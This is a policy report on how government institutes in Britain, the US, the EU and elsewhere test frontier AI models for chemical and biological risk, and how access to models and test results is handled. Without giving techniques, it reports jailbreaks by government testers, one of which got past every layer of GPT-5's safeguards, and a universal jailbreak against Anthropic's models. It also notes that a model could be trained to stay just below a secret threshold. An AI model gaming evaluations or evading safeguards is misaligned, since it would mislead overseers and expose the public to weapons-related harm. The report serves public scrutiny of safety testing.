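Some of the people who know the newest models best work for firms that have developers as clients. It seems more practical for governments to limit these firms' role than to refuse to hire them. The firms can write questions and recruit experts, while civil servants run the tests and interpret the scores, which gives contractors less influence over the conclusion. Both institutes already divide the work roughly this way, but they need enough biologists on staff to notice when a contractor's test is flawed.

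## What do institutes in other countries do?

Unlike the British and US institutes, the European Union's AI Office is a regulator with legal power over AI companies, and it has hired outside groups to supply its chem-bio tests. Germany and Australia were still setting up their institutes in 2026. Several other countries have tested models jointly with AISI, but on subjects other than chemistry and biology.

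| Body | Chem-bio staff | Chem-bio tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | A safety lead with a background in biology; more specialists sought for 2027 | Bought from a consortium that includes SecureBio |
| Germany | Institute still planned, with cybersecurity as its stated aim | Institute not yet running |
| Australia | Institute still being set up in May 2026 | Unclear |
| Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Unclear | Unclear; joint exercises in 2025 covered other subjects |
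| India | Unclear | Unclear; not among the listed participants in those exercises |

"Unclear" doesn't mean "none". The joint exercises show what institutes have done together, not whom each of them employs.

### What the AI Office can make companies do

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents among the harms these developers must address.

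Three articles of the Act give the office its main powers, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when that information isn't enough or when its Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk. The developer has to give access, which can include source code.
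- Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover of €200 million, and €300 million for one with a turnover of €10 billion.

If a company refused to allow tests of a model with its biological filters switched off, the AI Office could demand access and fine the company for refusing. AISI and CAISSI have no comparable powers, so AISI could only repeat its request.

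These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with developers, rather than the strongest powers, as the office's "first tool of choice". On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

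### Chemical and biological risk in the code of practice

The Act sets out developers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

CBRN is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer identifies a risk, estimates how likely and how severe it is, and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the process applies to each major decision, such as releasing a new model or starting a large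 training run.

Developers therefore can't leave biology out, but they have a lot of freedom in how they test. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that developers use different methods, expert baselines and report formats, which makes their results hard to compare. Developers have also focused on the standard public version of a model and given less consistent attention to versions for approved customers, which may have weaker safeguards. GovAI wants developers to report uplift in a standard format and to say in advance what they will do if a model reaches a given level of capability. Some of its nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code.

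It is less certain whether the Act covers specialised biological AI tools. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) examines a large protein model, finds the Act's wording ambiguous, and argues that the model's developer should have the same duties as the makers of the most advanced language models. Tech Policy Press sees a contradiction between the Act, which shows obvious concern about biological models, and the Commission's guidelines, which use training compute as a criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose. Biological tools are typically much smaller than frontier language models, so a threshold based on size is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. If the narrower reading is right, the EU has stronger powers than Britain over chatbots but may have none of these powers over the kind of tool that AISI's chem-bio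 team tested in October 2026.

### Who at the office knows biology?

The office's lead of AI safety has a background in biology and worked on AI and the life sciences at AISI, according to *Friederike Grosse-Holz*, a speaker biography from the CPDP data protection conference. The office hasn't described a separate chem-bio team like the ones in London and Washington.

The European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that its AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity" (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit in July. The office has sought outside help on five kinds of risk, and if 40 people divided their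 time equally among them, eight would work on CBRN. AISI has around 20 people on chemistry and biology alone, and the European unit's emphasis on cybersecurity suggests that its real number is below eight.

The European Commission's AI Office is inviting applications for about 40 contract posts in 2027, if the budget allows (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). Only some of the posts are scientific, since the office also wants lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The notice describes ten types of technology specialist, one of which is an expert in a particular area of risk, such as CBRN.

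Applicants to the Brussels team must be EU citizens and pass a multiple-choice test for EU contract staff. The first contract lasts one year, with extensions up to six. The eligibility conditions don't include security clearance, whereas AISI's scientists need Developed Vetting, which typically requires long residence in Britain. A Spanish virologist who had just finished a doctorate in Madrid could therefore apply at once. But a team without clearances can't easily use secret information about past weapons programmes.

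The EU AI Office has also been slow to fill senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it still had no safety unit head or lead scientific adviser after applications for the adviser's job had closed. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed an adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The office can also call on the 60 independent experts of its Scientific Panel, which had recently met for the first time.

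### The European evaluation contract

For now, the office is buying much of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. The package had six parts, five for different kinds of risk and one for software to test agents. The CBRN part was worth about €1.8 million, or €600,000 a year over three years. The ceiling NIST set for its five firms averages a similar amount per year, but those firms have only the right to receive orders, while the European winner has a programme of work.

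FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the winning group, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of CBRN threats, and Equistamp for evaluation engineering.

The consortium and the AI Office first hold workshops to describe how someone might misuse a model and what level of capability would be worrying. The consortium then fits existing tests into that framework, develops new ones and writes a standard procedure for reporting the results. It also briefs the Commission on new models and incidents. The AI Office can order red-teaming and uplift studies when it needs them, according to the European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*.

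SecureBio supplies the biological tests. It will adapt ready-made ones, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for dangers that existing tests miss. It will also measure how well experts score, check the tests' quality and build software to run them the same way on each new model.

The Virology Capabilities Test is a quick way to start, but developers already use it. The Commission also asked for new tests that it can keep private, and those should be the more valuable part of the contract.

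The EU relies more on outsiders to design its evaluations than the UK or the US does. AISI's own staff work out what an attacker would need help with, while the EU contract has outsiders help define the threats and thresholds as well as write the questions. This is a reasonable way for a young office to catch up, but it would become awkward if the office wanted to use a result to punish a company. SecureBio has also taken money from OpenAI, so a rival facing a fine could argue that the evidence came from its competitor's supplier. The office would need its own biologists to explain and defend the test.

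### The International Network

Governments can compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is not a regulator. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator. Members include the EU, the UK, the US, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the Network's new focus as the science behind evaluation.

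The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint exercises. The first, a pilot in November 2024, mainly compared methods. Members recorded how each of them tested the same model and ran it on two software platforms, one of them AISI's Inspect. The network presented lessons about the testing process instead of conclusions about the model.

Neither of the two exercises in 2025 covered chemistry or biology. In February, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In July they tested agents, and the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity as problem areas. The AI Office was one of three members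 that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The choice of subjects is understandable, because nine governments can share a question about fraud without much harm if it leaks, whereas a good question about producing a virus, with its marking scheme, could help somebody make one. The US, which has one of the few known government chem-bio teams, isn't listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise. It tested two models jointly with Britain in 2024, but the British institute kept its biology results private.

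Since then the Network has moved towards written guidance. It met in Seoul in 2026, and in July it published a best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). The guide starts with defining objectives and choosing tests to match, as NIST's draft on benchmarks does. This advice also applies to biology tests, and members can follow it without sharing their questions with one another.

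### Britain's agreements with Australia and Germany

Other governments became more eager to work with AISI because of its findings on hacking rather than biology. In April 2026, the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

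Britain and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding on 25 May. It commits both countries to sharing information on AI capabilities and risks, and best practices for testing, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The UK Government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* adds research findings and gives AI's growing cyber capabilities as the background to the agreement. Australia had signed a similar memorandum with Canada in March.

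The UK's agreement with Germany is a joint statement covering research, testing and international standards, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. LawAI, a legal research organisation, explains that Germany's institute will have no regulatory role and will begin as a "virtual" body drawing on two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. The first deals with cybersecurity and the second mainly with telecoms and energy networks, so neither is an obvious source of biological expertise. The Decoder, a technology news site, says the new institute's goal is to assess how advanced models affect German cybersecurity. The German industry group Bitkom wants it to follow the British model as closely as possible, which would eventually mean covering chemistry and biology too.

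AISI could keep a promise to share "best practices" by telling Australia how it checks an autograder, without handing over any virology questions. It could also share "research findings" without the data behind them. Both partners were still building their institutes, so at first most of the knowledge will probably come from AISI.

### Should each country build its own team?

The strongest argument against each government having its own chem-bio team is the shortage of people. Nine governments took part in the July 2025 exercise. If each had a team the size of AISI's, they would need about 180 specialists, about 160 more than AISI has now. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators who can assess frontier models as very thin, and few of them are biologists. Nine teams would also ask the same developers for early access to the same models, often in the same fortnight.

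Secrecy is another reason to keep the number of teams small, because a leak of sensitive test questions could help an attacker and spoil the test. Suppose each institute that holds the questions has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year (an invented figure). The chance of a leak within five years is then about 10% with one holder and about 64% with ten independent holders.

A country that relies on another country's team has to trust that team's results. AISI says it shares chem-bio findings with allied governments. A French official who learned that a model had scored 60% above the experts would still need to know which skills the test covered and how good the experts were. Without the test questions, France would be in much the same position as an outside scientist reading AISI's public reports.

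Institutes find it hard to exchange staff. A biologist from Singapore on a one-year visit to AISI wouldn't normally meet the residence rules for Developed Vetting, and CAISI employs only US citizens, though it has other arrangements for guests. Secret intelligence about attackers is even harder to share with a partner, although it is the knowledge that most improves a chem-bio test.

Institutes can cooperate without sharing everything. One could run a partner's questions on a model and return only the scores, or two could test the same model with separate questions and compare their conclusions. The second method also guards against a shared mistake, which is a good reason to have more than one team in the world, but not a good reason to have nine.

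The EU has the strongest case for building a full team because it is the only one of these bodies known to need evidence for legal decisions about models. It could hardly order a company to withdraw a model based on a British test that neither the Commission nor the company could examine. Smaller countries could manage with two or three specialists who know enough to question another institute's results. They could spend the rest of their money on problems a foreign team is unlikely to study, such as how well a model's biological safeguards work in their own languages.

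## How do the teams get access to models, and what happens to their results?

The EU's AI Office can order a company to hand over a model, but the British and American teams have to ask for access. Companies have mostly agreed, on terms that give testers a good deal of access but let the companies control what happens after testing.

### What the agreements grant

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. Access after release is useful because developers keep changing their safeguards and users keep finding new ways around them. But the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't cover other frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

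The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI partly filled that second gap, and they also cover tests before and after release. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Digital Policy Alert (2026), in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, writes only that they "may" do so. Both can be true if the agreements allow companies to provide such versions but do not require it.

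Public descriptions of the agreements don't specify what a company may refuse. Since the arrangement is voluntary, a company could presumably withhold a particular version, send it late or stop taking part. It might have good reason to, since a model without safeguards is dangerous if it leaks, and a model's weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The institute also needs to keep its biology questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train a model on them. Edwards reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If that works, an institute could test a model on secret questions without either side seeing what the other wants to protect.

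The UK also relies on developers' consent for access to their models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release, and AISI has since tested unreleased models from several of them.

| Arrangement | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | No provision for public transparency; other developers left out |
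| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Models before and after release, often with weaker safeguards or none; classified testing possible | Right to refuse not described in public |
| UK arrangements | Unreleased models from several developers, sometimes with details of their safeguards | No legal power to demand a model |
| US framework under the order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days with models that pass a secret threshold | Voluntary; threshold based on hacking ability |

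### From a test to a system card

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. It is often the only place where the public learns that a government tested the model.

According to OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the company gave CAISI and AISI early access to the model, and both tested its biological, chemical and cyber capabilities as well as its safeguards. AISI also received prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on biological content, and the reasoning of the monitor, a separate model that checks answers for hazardous material. With this information, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't have, AISI could look for weaknesses much more efficiently.

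AISI's testers found several jailbreaks that defeated the model's own refusals. The monitor flagged the answers from all but one of them, which got past every layer. OpenAI wrote that it was patching this jailbreak, and that anyone developing such an attack in practice would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

The private report gave OpenAI a chance to fix the flaw before attackers heard of it, as security researchers usually do with software flaws. AISI says it also shares chem-bio findings with UK officials and allied governments, but what any official did with this one isn't public. OpenAI decided whether the patch was good enough and when to release the model. The card discloses the flaw in the safeguards but gives no scores from either government's capability tests, so readers can't tell how much dangerous knowledge the safeguards were meant to block.

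Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is less informative. It says that the US AI Safety Institute and AISI tested the model before release for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others, but doesn't say what they found. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards than its predecessors because it couldn't rule out that the model would give meaningful help with weapons of these kinds. Its published reasons came mainly from its own tests. The government results may have supported the decision or made no difference to it.

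OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) picks out the biology tests that were new to him. OpenAI or specialists working with it ran all of these tests, so they are useful mainly for comparison with the government's role. In one, the model estimated whether an experiment would support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the firm Sequitur Research had it run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. Two experts in pandemic science questioned a version without safeguards to see whether it would devise new biological threats. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways.

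OpenAI published that verdict but kept the detailed findings secret, because describing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. The precaution is sensible, but it has the same weakness as a system card's summary of a government test. The developer chooses what the public reads, and nobody outside can compare it with the full report.

### Did any finding change a product?

Developers say they have changed their safeguards in response to the teams' findings. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by training its classifiers further. Anthropic reported the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because government testers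 had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for many different harmful requests.

Both companies have an interest in appearing responsive, and they decide which findings to mention. But admitting that civil servants broke their safeguards is unflattering, which makes their accounts more believable. The accounts are also consistent with AISI's Trends Report, which found that some models' biological safeguards had become much harder to bypass. However, the Trends Report doesn't link any improvement to a particular report by AISI's testers, so there is no institute account to compare with the companies'.

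All of these changes were repairs to safeguards. It is much harder to find a case where a developer delayed or cancelled a release after a government measured the model's ability in biology or chemistry. That may be partly because late-stage test results are mainly useful for improving safeguards. A company can patch a jailbreak in days, but removing knowledge from a finished model is difficult, so its most practical response to a high capability score is also to strengthen the safeguards.

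In the most forceful American intervention so far, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to disable its newest models in June 2026, citing, according to the company, unspecified national security concerns. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told White House officials about researchers who had found a way past the guardrails of one of the models, Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service describes Fable 5 as having advanced cyber capabilities. Neither account mentions a chem-bio test by CAISI.

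The episode suggests that testing is less voluntary than it sounds. The government can't compel a company to submit a model for testing, but it got one taken off the market within days. A developer may reasonably think it safer to let CAISI find a problem first than to have a business partner report it to the White House.

### Why AISI doesn't name the models

Unlike a system card, which covers a named model, AISI's Trends Report pools results, so readers learn how the best models performed but not which models they were. AISI withholds some methods because it worries about misuse. The same concern could apply to names, since a malicious reader could use a ranking to find the model that gave the best laboratory advice or had the weakest safeguards.

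This reason is strong for results about a safeguard flaw that hasn't been fixed, or about an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. It is weaker for results about the abilities of a closed model whose safeguards work. Companies already advertise their models' scientific ability, so a malicious reader would have little need for AISI's help to find a capable one.

Continued access is probably at least as important, since a company that expects an embarrassing headline might send its next model late or not at all. Some evidence weighs against this fear. In 2024 the British and American institutes published joint reports that named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and Anthropic and OpenAI still gave both governments early access the following year. The UK left its biology results out of those reports, however, so they don't show how a company would react to a bad biology result. SecureBio's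 experience is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave it GPT-6.2 Astra to test before release even after its critical report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might be less tolerant of a government than of a supplier it knows well, but it evidently doesn't cut off every tester who criticises it by name.

Pooling the scores also hides an unreleased model's individual scores, which are commercially sensitive, and detailed results that could show a hostile state which abilities the British government worries about most.

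But leaving out the models' names makes AISI's secret tests even harder to check. A university virologist who doubts that models beat experts at troubleshooting can't try other questions on the same models, because AISI hasn't said which ones it tested. A developer that thought AISI had set up its model badly could complain in private, but the public would never hear of the dispute.

Pooled results also put no pressure on any one company. Suppose five developers release models with poor biological safeguards, and four fix the problem. AISI could truthfully write that "some" safeguards had improved without naming the fifth company, which would lose no customers. ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety testing, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. That data would be of little use to car buyers if it didn't name the cars.

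CAISI has been more willing to name models when they are Chinese. In his letter asking for the centre's research to be published, Budd cited its reports on DeepSeek from September 2025 and May 2026, and argued that such work helps American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. CAISI can test a Chinese model whose weights are public without the company's cooperation. But if the centre names only those models, companies that never agreed to cooperate will have the most to fear from publicity, while its American partners get their results in private.

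Delaying publication would meet most of the objections to naming models. AISI could publish a named safeguard result once the developer has had time to fix the fault, and a named capability score once a newer model has replaced the old one. By then the information would be much less useful to an attacker, and outsiders could still see which companies had been slow. Like the pooled report, delayed results would not help someone deciding today whether a new model is safe.

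### What the US framework requires

The US framework for testing models before release is legally voluntary for developers. It comes from the June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, in which the White House ruled out using the relevant section to require licences or permits for new models.

The order sets out a voluntary process. The developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The government must protect the developer's secrets while it has the model.

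The order lets officials decide when sharing an assessment with developers is "appropriate", so a company could learn that its model had passed the threshold without learning exactly why. That would be a step back from AISI's handling of GPT-5, where the developer needed the details to repair the fault.

Thirty days would be enough for many chem-bio tests, since SecureBio needed only 18 days for GPT-6.2 Astra. A laboratory study with volunteers would take longer, so the best evidence on uplift would still come after release.

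The more basic problem for biology is that the threshold depends only on cyber capability. A general-purpose model that is good at biology will often be good at programming too, and may qualify for that reason. A specialised protein-design tool can't hack anything, so it would never qualify, however dangerous its designs were. For chemistry and biology, CAISSI's agreements with five companies therefore remain the main route to early access. The announcements of those agreements concern frontier models from large developers, a group that includes few makers of biological AI tools.

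How the framework works in practice is mostly secret. The administration finished it by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

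After officials met large technology companies on 4 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. An exemption spares small developers a process designed for large ones. For biological risk, however, testing before release matters most for open models, because developers cannot take them back. GLM-5.2's science scores also suggest that a low price does not reliably indicate low ability.

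Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government released 132 pages in September, nearly all of them blacked out. Its lead lawyer on the case, Deana El-Mallawany of Protect Democracy, told Marcus that secret rules known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and for mistakes that openness could prevent. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

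There are good reasons to hide the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, since a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to stay just below it. Those reasons don't seem to apply to the rules on who must be asked, how long a review lasts and what a company may decline. The public would need to see those rules to judge whether the framework is being followed.

On 29 September the White House added an accord with industry. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration hadn't explained how it would monitor them, ABC News reported.

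Even people who accept a voluntary and partly classified system want someone to check it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody placed to catch its errors. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres as outside assessors, while the NSA and other agencies keep the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI developers. But an extra assessor would take time, and the whole review may last no more than 30 days.

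The proposal concerns hacking, but it might suit biology even better. Outsiders can't scrutinise a secret biology test either, and some federally funded centres already employ biologists. One of them, Los Alamos National Laboratory, ran the small study of novices making proinsulin. Its scientists could examine CAISI's questions and marking schemes without making them public, and a one-sentence confirmation that they had done so would give outsiders more reason to trust the result.

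Congress could also make testing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service says the present approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the government defines covered models too narrowly. It lists one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and one draft that would set rules for transparency and security testing. Judging by its title, the bill is unlikely to lead to tests of weapons knowledge. Until Congress passes a law that covers such tests, an American company can release a model without first giving government biologists access to it.
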